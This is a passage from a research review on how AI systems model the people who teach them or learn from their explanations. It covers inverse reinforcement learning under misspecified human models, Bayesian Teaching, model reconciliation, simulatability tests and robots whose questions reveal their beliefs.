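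Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested all four pairings of teacher and learner with simulated robot arms that rearranged blocks. After 100 demonstrations per goal, a "pragmatic" learner with an ordinary teacher identified 61.3% of goals, while a literal learner with an informative teacher identified 49.6%. After 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the figures were 76.0% and 80.0%. The result at 100 demonstrations is not clear evidence against the ranking, because the "pragmatic" learner has no model of its teacher. It gets an extra reward when it can recognise the goal of its own movements, which helps it interpret any teacher.

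### Better predictions can lead to worse inferences

Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that giving the teacher-aware robot a human model that predicts behaviour more accurately can make the robot perform worse. The example has two possible goals and three possible actions. We can picture the goals as two kinds of customer on the car site, and the actions as clicks on a cheap, medium or expensive car.

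The site has records of nine customers. Of three bargain hunters, two clicked on the cheap car and one on the medium car. Of six luxury buyers, two clicked on the medium car and four on the expensive one. Two human models predict these clicks with the following probabilities:

| Customer | Model | Cheap | Medium | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain hunter | A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Luxury buyer | A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
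| Luxury buyer | B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records exactly. We score each model by multiplying the probabilities it gave to the nine clicks. Model A scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033, and Model B scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model A therefore gave these clicks four times the probability that Model B did.

Now suppose the site sees only the clicks and has to infer the kind of customer, starting from even odds. Both models identify everyone who clicked on the cheap or expensive car. After a medium click, model A gives each kind of customer a probability of 1/2, while model B gives 1/3 to a bargain hunter and 2/3 to a luxury buyer. One bargain hunter and two luxury buyers clicked on the medium car, so the scores for inference are:

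- Model A: (1/2)³ = 0.125
- Model B: (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148

Model B predicts worse but infers better. (The paper has an exponent of 3 in the last formula, which would reverse the result. This is a slip, because the paper's own tables give 2.)

In this example, model B wins because one error cancels another. The site assumes that both kinds of customer are equally common, but the records contain twice as many luxury buyers. If the site started from the correct proportions, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. A designer can't count on having the correct proportions, though. More generally, a model can improve its predictions by capturing habits common to everyone, which reveal little about what any one person wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. After training, people's choices were easier to predict, but the agent learned less from them.

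Designers could instead choose the model that gives the best inferences. Milli and Dragan point out that this makes the model much harder to fit, because each score then depends on every goal the person might have had.

### How much damage can a small error do?

No model of human behavior is perfect, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the goal an agent infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from how they act. They prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

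The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as in steering. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose rewards the agent gets badly wrong. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions that the agent observed. They consider it unlikely that a real person would differ from the model in just those actions.

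The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never switch them to vanilla. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where θ\* stands for the true rewards and θ̂ for the inferred ones. D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. If designers halve the error in the human model, they halve the ceiling on the squared error in the rewards.

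Hong and colleagues found this pattern with simulated people who overestimated their control, undervalued later rewards or were still learning the task. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred rewards improved as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. But the imitation pooled all ten players, which hides the differences between people that hurt the teacher-aware robot in the grid simulations. The agent also had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad.

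Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard human models an agent can tolerate when it has unlimited data. An agent that assumes people always act optimally has no guarantee of learning correctly if they deviate at all. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality still learns which behaviour is best, provided that people take every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. If it must also correctly rank all other behaviours, the only error it can tolerate is a wrong value of β.

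A wrong β is harmless here because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. When the agent has seen only a few answers, though, a wrong β makes it too confident or not confident enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same result about β and adds a guarantee for people who are slightly mistaken about the task. If rewards close to the true ones would explain everything the person does, the inferred rewards work in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. The guarantee probably doesn't cover someone who loops over safe tiles to teach, because rewards close to the true ones wouldn't explain the loops.

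None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two sets of rewards from 0, where both rank all behaviour the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. With even a tiny error in the discount factor, an agent can't guarantee that the rewards it infers are less than 0.5 from the true ones, which is about the distance between unrelated rewards.

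To see why, suppose someone can walk to work directly or through a park. Whatever the rewards for each route, we could add 90 points for entering the park and subtract 100 for leaving it. If the person counts the next step's reward at 90%, these changes cancel, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. They would behave the same way with or without the changes, so an agent can't tell which rewards they have. But if the agent assumes 91%, the changes make the park route worth 1 point less. Changes a thousand times larger would make it worth 1,000 points less, which could easily reverse the agent's choice of route.

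A similar problem arises if the agent is wrong about how the person thinks the environment works. In an example by Skalse and Abate, two sets of rewards are identical on a slippery floor, but on a firm floor one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left.

Hong and colleagues conclude, less pessimistically, that a small error about discounting causes only a limited error in the inferred rewards. The two results are compatible because they assume that only one set of rewards best fits the data, which excludes cases like the park. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption rarely holds. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between θ̂ and θ\*, because two sets of rewards can be close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders.

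In practice, the effect of a wrong model of the person depends heavily on which rewards the agent considers possible. A designer can exclude strange ones, such as huge rewards for entering a park and huge penalties for leaving it. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the person's real rewards must still be among those the agent considers.

The errors also appear in simulations, not only in theoretical worst cases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that irrational behaviour sometimes even helped an agent that knew the kind of irrationality involved. Always assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced an agent's accuracy far more than the irrationality itself ever did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a poor reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much better one further away. An agent that assumes Boltzmann rationality then concludes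 that the two rewards are about equally good.

### Letting the agent adapt to each person

If people differ, an agent could allow for several kinds of teacher or estimate which kind it has. Milli and Dragan tried both. They gave the teacher-aware robot the mixture of literal and informative behaviour, which fitted people far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. It also made no difference when the robot estimated how informative each person was. A mixture did help in the word search with ten people, who could see how each answer changed the next question.

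Language models might adapt without an explicit formula. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in a block-building game with two speakers, Pia and Lisa. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. Pia did so only when the builder could work out the missing detail from the previous step. When Lisa did so, working it out that way gave the wrong answer in eight of 12 cases.

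The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and could give up 5 to ask a question. When Pia gave an incomplete instruction, a builder who relied on the context earned 10 points, while one who asked earned 5. When Lisa gave one, relying on the context lost 3.3 points on average, while asking still earned 5. A builder who had worked out this difference should therefore always have asked about Lisa's incomplete instructions and never about Pia's.

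| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted its questions much to the speaker. In a separate test, however, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported clearly lower confidence after incomplete instructions from Lisa, so they had detected a difference that barely affected their questions. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed its ratings. In an earlier study with the same instructions, people who asked questions did so in 37.1% of Lisa's rounds and 27.5% of Pia's, although they never got an answer. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that designers should test both how an agent behaves with different people and what it reports about them.

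An agent can also try to detect when its model of the person is failing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) builds on work in which robots check how probable a person's actions are under their model. If the actions are improbable under every goal the robot knows, it can give less weight to its conclusions. This could catch a swerve or a loop that fits no known goal, but not an action that looks like a lesson when the person wasn't trying to teach.

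Two papers from May 2026 relax the model of human behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* replaces the formula for behaviour with a limit on how far each person falls short of the best result. The agent keeps every set of rewards consistent with all of these limits, and each additional person can narrow the list. This avoids relying on a wrong formula, but someone still has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict could rule out the true rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the common assumption that people's behaviour stays the same over time, and studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning the task.

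### Helping people teach

Milli and Dragan suggest changing how people teach instead, by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz had already tested a related idea in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (2014). They found that people often don't choose the best examples for a machine on their own. People taught substantially better, in three kinds of task, when they were given instructions derived from algorithms for optimal teaching, such as which kinds of examples to show.

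Instructions take time to read and have to suit the particular learner. People may also pick up what a learner needs by watching it. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021), 800 people each taught one of two simple algorithms to reproduce a coloured map by labelling a few of its points. They got no explanation of the algorithm, but they saw its current boundaries drawn over the map and could use them to choose the next point. Göpfert and colleagues call an algorithm intuitive if people get better at teaching it under these conditions, and report first evidence that this kind of intuition affects how well people and machines work together.

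Both methods can help a literal learner, which works without a theory of why people chose their examples. They could also make a teacher-aware learner less risky. In the grass example, the teacher-aware learner did better than the literal one once more than a third of people were informative, and guidance could raise that share.

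## Are explanations better when the agent models the person learning from them?

An agent can use a model of a person to predict what they would conclude from each possible explanation, then give the one that should give them the most accurate understanding of its behavior. In trials, this has sometimes helped people predict what an AI system would do, but most of the gains were small or appeared only in some cases. The clearest gain came from a robot that also tested people and corrected their mistakes, though people did not feel that they understood the robot any better.

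### Choosing an example for one listener

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every step and 3 points for crossing mud. The robot shows people a few routes and lets them infer these rewards, because they may find it hard to work out its routes from the numbers alone.

Suppose a viewer thinks that crossing mud might cost the robot as much as one, three or five extra steps. The true answer is three. The robot can show one of two routes:

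- **Detour:** The robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, which rules out a cost of one.
- **Crossing:** The robot goes through the mud because the way round would take four extra steps, which rules out a cost of five.

The better choice depends on what the viewer already believes:

| Viewer's starting belief | Cost of one, three or five | Belief in three after the detour | Belief in three after the crossing |
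|---|---|---|---|
| Mud hardly matters | 60%, 30%, 10% | 75% | 33% |
| Mud is very costly | 10%, 30%, 60% | 33% | 75% |

Bayesian Teaching turns this choice into a general rule. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, write it as

P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) · P_T(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) · P_T(D′),

where the sum runs over every set of examples D′ that the agent could show. Θ (theta) is what the listener should conclude, and P_L(Θ | D) is how strongly the modelled listener would believe it after seeing the examples D. P_T(D) is any preference the agent has in advance, such as for showing fewer examples. Without such a preference, the formula gives the detour a probability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.33) = 69% for the viewer who thinks mud hardly matters. A designer can also have the agent always show the example with the highest probability.

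This is the same formula as for an informative teacher, with the agent as the teacher. The explanation it selects can only be as good as P_L, the model of the listener. If the robot mistook one of these viewers for the other, it would choose the wrong route.

### People expect the AI to think as they do

An explanation has to start from what people already believe. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) studied this with an image classifier, a program that labels photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two labels and predicted which label the classifier had chosen, whether or not that label was correct. One photograph showed a barn, but the classifier had chosen "flagpole".

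One group of 76 people saw only the photograph and the labels. Another group of 66 also saw four example images, two for each label, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. The researchers chose the examples using a second classifier as the model of the listener. They trained it on each candidate set of four images and favoured sets that made it give the same label as the original classifier.

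| Share of labels predicted correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People without an explanation mostly assumed that the classifier would agree with them, which the researchers call belief projection. The explanations made people more willing to expect a mistake, which raised the overall score because the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of these photographs. If it had been right on three-quarters of them, and people's success rates for its right answers and for its wrong answers had stayed the same, the explanations would have lowered the overall score from 72% to 70%. The explanations could still be worthwhile if missing a mistake is worse than suspecting one that isn't there.

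Only part of this result can be attributed to the listener model. Across all 631 participants, the saliency maps accounted for the better detection of mistakes. But the maps' calculation is mathematically equivalent to an existing method, so designers could have produced them without modeling the listener. The examples are a better test of whether the listener model helps. Examples chosen with it beat random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly when it was wrong (p = 0.08). Showing examples of any kind was not significantly better than showing none.

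A second classifier is also an odd stand-in for a person. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, built a listener model from how people interpret saliency maps. It assumes that people start by expecting the AI to agree with them, then compare the AI's map with the one they would have drawn to justify each label:

P(label | map, photo) ∝ exp(−λ · (1 − similarity)) · P(label | photo)

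Here λ (lambda) sets how sharply belief falls as the two maps become less alike. Suppose a person thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI chose "toaster" and a 30% chance it chose "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the person's map for "toaster" and 0.8 to their map for "quill". If λ is 4, seeing the AI's map raises the person's belief in "quill" from 30% to 76%.

The researchers tested the model on 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had mislabelled. They took the starting beliefs from 41 people who saw no maps and chose the true label 73% of the time. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label. The model then predicted the answers of 46 people who saw the AI's maps. Across photographs, the rank correlation between people's predicted and actual success was 0.86. The starting beliefs alone must explain some of this correlation, but including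 the maps made the predictions significantly more accurate (p = 0.006).

The maps raised people's success at predicting the classifier's output by an average of 8 percentage points, but lowered it for 33 of the 89 photographs. The model captured harmful maps as well as helpful ones, so a designer could use it to withhold maps that would probably mislead people. The trial did not test this use, which would currently be laborious because people have to mark up every photograph first.

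### When the agent has the wrong model of its viewer

To work with a robot, or to approve a program that prescribes drugs, people need to predict its behaviour in general, not just one decision. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its actions. A policy summary shows what the agent does in a few situations, and the viewer has to infer what it would do in others.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, compared two models of how viewers predict an agent's actions from a summary of its behavior. In the inverse reinforcement learning model, the viewer infers the agent's goal and then plans as the agent would. In the imitation learning model, the viewer finds the most similar situation in the summary and copies the action.

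In simulations, summaries were much less useful when they were based on the wrong model of the learner. A simulated viewer correctly predicted 67% to 100% of actions when the summary suited its way of learning, and 11% to 33% when it didn't. These figures are for the summaries and test questions that the researchers later gave to people.

The effect on people was much smaller. In the trial, 147 people each studied one summary and predicted nine actions. One task used a simulated HIV treatment, with the disease and drug names disguised, and the other used an agent moving across a grid of coloured tiles.

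| Task | Summary for copying | Summary for inferring goals | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described copying from similar cases, and only one described inferring a goal. The summary designed for copying helped them significantly. On the grid, 27% described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the other answers were too vague to classify. People who said they inferred a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who said they copied, but the goal inferrers did no better with the summary designed for inferring goals.

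One reason may be that people paid attention to features the models left out. Some thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it used only the colours of the tiles. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts of patients' test results. A designer who correctly guesses that people copy from similar cases still has to know which cases people see as similar.

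### Robots that anticipate what the viewer expects

Viewers learn more from a demonstration that differs from what they expected, and Lee, Admoni and Simmons wanted their robot to take this into account. Their earlier method assumed that viewers infer a reward, but it compared each route only with alternatives in which the robot changed one action and then acted as well as possible. A person who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect it to avoid mud along the whole route.

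The new method samples several beliefs that the viewer might hold and works out which route each belief would lead the viewer to expect. It then picks the demonstration that rules out the most wrong beliefs, updates its model of the viewer and repeats.

To test the two methods, the researchers had 216 people learn about agents in three tasks from five to seven demonstrations each, then predict the best route in six new environments per task. The new method made no significant difference overall (p = 0.49). It raised the share of correct routes on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

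The listener model was better at predicting which tests people would find hard than at choosing how to teach them. It rated a test as hard if few of the beliefs a viewer might hold would lead to the correct route. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

It also assumed that people learned what each demonstration was meant to teach. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) had the robot test whether they did. The robot tracks what the person might believe using a particle filter, a large set of possible beliefs that each have a weight. A demonstration lowers the weight of beliefs that don't fit it. When the person gets a test question wrong, the robot shifts weight towards beliefs that would explain the mistake. If the answer conflicts strongly with everything the robot had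 assumed, the robot resets the filter.

Three groups of 68 people learned about two agents. The researchers measured regret, here the points a person's predicted route would lose compared with the best one:

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations selected in advance | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| The same, plus extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

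The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with fixed demonstrations (p = 0.027). The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups, so the gain did not come from more teaching. Most of the gain came from the harder task, in which the agent could pick up a skateboard to travel with less effort. Regret on that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

This is good evidence for checking what people have learned, but it does not show how much the updated listener model contributed. All three groups saw demonstrations that the researchers had selected with some model of the learner. The third group also got feedback and repeated tests, which can help people learn even without an updated model. A better trial would give two groups the same tests and feedback, and use the updated model to choose the extra demonstrations for only one group.

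The approach is still developing. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a proposal to choose demonstrations based on the user's current belief about the agent's reward, using Bayesian updating throughout.

### Letting people choose their own examples

People may know better than the agent what confuses them. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a program that combines a model of the listener with questions from the user. The program starts with 24 to 32 guesses that a person might make about a robot's policy and plans a sequence of examples to correct the wrong ones. Users can also set up a situation and ask what the robot would do.

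The researchers tested it with 24 people recruited at a university. Each person learned about three simulated robots, which did rescue, navigation and recycling work, and used a different teaching method for each:

- **Fixed:** An earlier algorithm, which also models the user's beliefs, chose all the examples.
- **Self-directed:** The person chose all the examples.
- **Mixed:** The person could combine their own examples with ones that the new program chose.

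After 25 examples, participants answered 20 questions about what the robot would do. They averaged 75% correct across the three methods. The method had no significant effect on their predictions (p = 0.17) or on how well they ranked the robot's goals (p = 0.22). Participants scored higher with the mixed method than with the fixed one for every robot, and the largest gap was 90% to 68%, for the recycling robot. But only eight people used each method with each robot, so these differences are uncertain.

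People who chose all their own examples did about as well as those who used the mixed method, so the trial provides no evidence that the program's listener model added anything to people's own sense of what they didn't know. The comparison with the fixed method is also weak, because the fixed examples came in runs of five consecutive steps, while people who could ask about 25 unrelated situations may have learned more simply because their examples were more varied.

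### Teaching with mistakes

Schoolteachers sometimes show students a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2025) tried this method for teaching people robot policies in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026. The wrong answers were routes based on mistakes that participants had often made in the 2024 trial by Lee and colleagues. Choosing examples this way relies on a simple listener model, based on what people in general tend to get wrong.

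All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations, then practised in three groups. One group predicted the robot's route in new environments. Another also explained their predictions in writing. The third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then corrected it. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how many routes they got right on the immediate test (p = 0.53) or the delayed one (p = 0.87). The groups that wrote explanations or corrected mistakes improved slightly between the two tests while the control group got worse, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.59). The thesis's abstract nevertheless presents it as a sign of better retention. The delayed test had only 8 to 12 people per group, so the trial could easily have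 missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that a larger trial would need at least 20 people per group.

Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and these 15 predicted routes better than most of the others. This supports the assumption that people who watch demonstrations infer a reward from them, at least in simple grid tasks. But almost no one seemed to reason this way in the HIV task.

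### Explaining only the difference

The methods so far leave the viewer to infer from examples how the agent works. An agent can instead state the facts that the person is missing. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes a method for this called model reconciliation. The agent compares its own model of the task with its estimate of what the person thinks that model is, and explains only the differences that matter to its plan.

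In the main example, a robot searches for injured people while a human commander follows its progress from elsewhere. Both start with the same map. The robot then discovers that fallen debris blocks the shortest path. It can clear the debris and take the path the commander expects, or it can take another path and explain why.

The model that the commander thinks the robot has of the task may differ from the robot's actual model. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes to the commander's version that would make the commander expect the robot's plan. It does this by searching through possible sets of changes and checking which plan the commander would expect after each one.

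Suppose the shortest path would take 10 minutes, a path through a courtyard 14 and one by the stairs 20. The robot finds that the shortest path and the stairs are both blocked, so it goes through the courtyard. It needs to tell the commander only that the shortest path is blocked. The stairs are slower than the courtyard, so mentioning them wouldn't change which path the commander expects.

The robot can also compromise by choosing a slightly worse plan that needs less explanation. This could be useful in an emergency, when a long explanation might take more time than the better plan saves.

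Model reconciliation keeps explanations short but depends on a good estimate of M_h. If the robot wrongly assumes that the commander already knows about the debris, it will leave out the one fact they need. The shared map makes such mistakes less likely here. In other settings, the agent may have to learn the person's model from past interactions, and people who need the same explanation may start with different beliefs.

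Kambhampati reports that people in a related study exchanged explanations of this kind and needed fewer of them when the behaviour matched their expectations. This suggests that the method resembles how people explain things to each other. It does not show whether the method helps people predict what a robot will do next.

### Predicting, feeling sure and trusting

People can feel that they understand an agent without being able to predict it, and they can trust it without either. Several of the trials with robots and other simulated agents measured both predictions and people's own ratings:

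| Trial | Effect on predictions | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2022 | None overall | More mental effort, no significant change in how informative the demonstrations seemed |
| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Better with the full method | No significant change in felt understanding |
| Qian and Unhelkar | Not significant | Ratings of the learning experience differed between methods (p = 0.049) |
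| Narayan | Not significant | No significant change in felt improvement or mental effort |

In the 2024 trial by Lee and colleagues, people's predictions improved, but a survey alone would not have shown this. In Qian and Unhelkar's trial, the survey suggested a benefit that the exam did not confirm. Tests can also make people more aware of what they don't know. In the skateboard task, people who got tests and feedback but no extra demonstrations rated the teaching as less usable than people who got no tests did.

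Trust is harder to interpret because more of it isn't always better. It is useful if people trust an AI system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Folke and colleagues tested this with seven radiology residents and a medical student, who looked at chest X-rays alongside an AI system that detects collapsed lungs and decided whether they would certify it for similar images. They said they would in 46 of 64 cases where the system was right and 25 of 64 where it was wrong.

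The explanations may not have produced this apparently well-placed trust. Participants could compare the system's diagnosis with their own, and their decisions mostly followed whether they agreed with it. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a wrong diagnosis, they gave this agreement as a reason. Examples selected with Bayesian Teaching, shown in half of all cases, made no reliable difference to their decisions.

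In a separate part of the trial, participants predicted the system's diagnosis before seeing it and were right for six of eight images on average. Someone who diagnosed every image correctly and assumed the system would too would have been right for four. However, this part had no comparison group without explanations. Participants also saw a map of the system's estimated probability of a collapsed lung at each point in the image. The system bases its diagnosis on those probabilities, so participants could probably read much of the answer from the map.

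### Language models as stand-in listeners

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers also test explanations on other programs. These tests measure simulatability, which is how well a listener can predict a system's outputs from its explanations. In forward simulation, the listener sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the listener sees the input, output and explanation for one case, then predicts what the system would do if the input changed.

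*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two stand-in listeners to predict a language model's outputs, one with explanations and one without. The explanations' score is how much more accurate the first listener is. If the two listeners predict 80% and 72% of the outputs correctly, the score is 8 percentage points. The paper trains a separate stand-in for each type of explanation to compare the types. It cites earlier work in which such scores rose with people's ratings of how useful the explanations were, but a high rating doesn't guarantee that an explanation helps people predict better.

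A capable stand-in may also not need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as listeners can bypass it. For example, a stand-in could solve the task itself and guess that the other model would give the same answer. People who looked at the photographs projected their own beliefs in a similar way, but a stand-in may share more of the other model's knowledge and mistakes. Its guesses could then be right even when a person would learn nothing from the explanation.

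*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has a more useful design, because it tests a language model's own explanations on both people and language-model judges. To tailor explanations to a listener, a designer could use a language-model judge to screen many candidates cheaply, then test the best ones on people who first predict the model's behavior without an explanation.

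## Can people tell what an agent believes from the questions it asks?

People sometimes can, but mainly when the agent chooses its questions partly to show what it believes. Keurulainen and colleagues hope that interaction will make agents explainable, because a person could infer what an agent already believes from what it asks, without reading a separate explanation. Their simulation shows that this is possible in principle. In small trials with a real robot, however, people misread questions that the robot had chosen purely to gain information. They understood it better when it also considered what its questions would reveal.

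### From a question back to a belief

A good active learner asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = H(before the answer) − average H(after the answer)

H is the agent's uncertainty in bits. In the earlier example, the car site starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the customer picks the expensive car, 0.77 bits remain, and if they pick the cheap one, 0.43 bits remain. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.53 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by 0.35 bits on average.

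An agent learns a lot from a question when it can't predict the answer but could if it knew what the person wanted. A question's usefulness therefore depends on what the agent already believes, so a person can infer those beliefs from the questions it asks. Suppose an agent on a car sales site asks a customer to choose between an $18,000 car and a $22,000 one. If the agent were already sure that the customer wanted to spend $60,000, it could predict the answer, so it would learn little by asking. It probably believes that the customer wants to spend about $20,000.

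We can write this reasoning as Boltzmann rationality followed by Bayesian updating:

P(question | belief) ∝ exp(β · information gain)

P(belief | question) ∝ P(question | belief) · P(belief)

Suppose the site can ask about two cheap cars or two expensive ones. Asking about the cheap cars would gain it 0.80 bits if it believed the customer was a bargain hunter and 0.05 bits if it believed they were a luxury buyer. The figures are reversed for the expensive cars. If β is 4 and the customer initially thinks the site is equally likely to hold either belief, one question about the cheap cars makes them 95% sure that it believes they are a bargain hunter.

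### The car-price simulation

Keurulainen and colleagues simulated a customer who reasons in this way. On the price scale, bargain hunters centred on −3 and luxury buyers on 3, and the site was 90% sure that the customer was a bargain hunter. After seeing five questions, the simulated customer looked for the belief that would have made those questions most informative. The belief it found was close enough to the site's real one to give a similar picture of which other questions would be informative.

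In a harder case, the site was only 60% sure of the group. Some of its questions helped separate the groups, while others narrowed the price within one of them. With 20 questions, the simulated customer could work out where the two groups were and that the site was unsure between them, but it didn't always recover the exact belief. The paper shows one example of each case and gives no success rate.

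The method is also biased towards uncertain beliefs. It picks the belief under which the agent would learn the most from its questions, without checking how much the agent would have learned from others, and an uncertain agent learns more from most questions. The question that gives 0.35 bits to a site that is 70% sure would give 0.16 bits to one that is 90% sure and 0.40 bits to one that thinks the odds are even. Whichever site asked it, the method would conclude that the site thought the odds were roughly even. A full calculation would compare each question with the others the site could have asked.

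The simulated customer then used the belief it had inferred to teach the site its true preference, which was 2.0, in the group that the site considered unlikely. It could show the site any two cars and say which was better. When it ignored the site's questions and assumed that the site had no opinion, it chose two cars close to 2.0. When it used the belief it had inferred from five questions, it compared a car at the centre of the wrong group with one at 2.0.

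A rough calculation shows why the second example works better. Suppose a car loses 1 point of reward for each unit between its price and the customer's ideal, and everyone in a group has the same ideal price, at the group's centre. The site's estimate of the chance that the customer is in the luxury group starts at 10%. It rises to 23% if the customer prefers a car at 2 to one at 1, and to 94% if they prefer a car at 2 to one at −3.

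The study had no human participants and did not measure whether this teaching reduced the amount of data needed. The simulated customer also knew the rule the site used to choose questions, which a real customer would have to guess. Keurulainen and colleagues suggest testing whether real people choose examples that target an agent's false belief, since those who do have probably noticed it. In the pilot by Colella and colleagues, people steered the optimiser much less well when they saw only its questions, which gives some reason to doubt that people can tell what an agent believes from its questions.

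### Questions that show what the agent has learned

An agent can make this easier by choosing questions that reveal its belief. Keurulainen and colleagues propose combining this aim with information gain, but a robotics group had already built and tested such a system. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, score each possible question as

score = information gain + λ · P(actual belief | recent questions)

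The last term is the probability that the person would assign to the robot's actual belief after seeing the question. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much this term counts. At λ = 0, the robot only tries to gain information.

To calculate that probability, the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. In Habibian and colleagues' model, people expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned, and they take differences between the options as signs that the robot is uncertain. The model doesn't assume that people think about information gain.

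Their main example is a robot that shows a person two ways of putting away dishes and asks which is better. It already knows that it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It could ask three kinds of question:

- **Informative:** One path stays low and stacks the dishes. The other stays high and so fails to stack them. The answer tells the robot a lot about height, but the person may think it is also unsure about stacking.
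- **Revealing:** Both paths stack the dishes, and both vary in height but have the same average. The person can see what the robot knows, but their answer tells it nothing new about height.
- **Both:** Both paths stack the dishes. One stays low, while the other starts high and comes down at the end.

As the robot learns, it gains less from each answer, so the score increasingly favours questions that reveal what it believes. Eventually, both options in a question look like the behaviour the robot has learned.

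### What people understood

In a first online study, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 people short sets of questions that a robot arm had chosen only to reveal what it believed. People correctly judged which of three preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001).

They then compared purely informative questions with the combined kind in an in-person study, where ten people each answered eight questions per task. Participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing (both p < 0.01), but their judgments of how well the robot had learned their preferences did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

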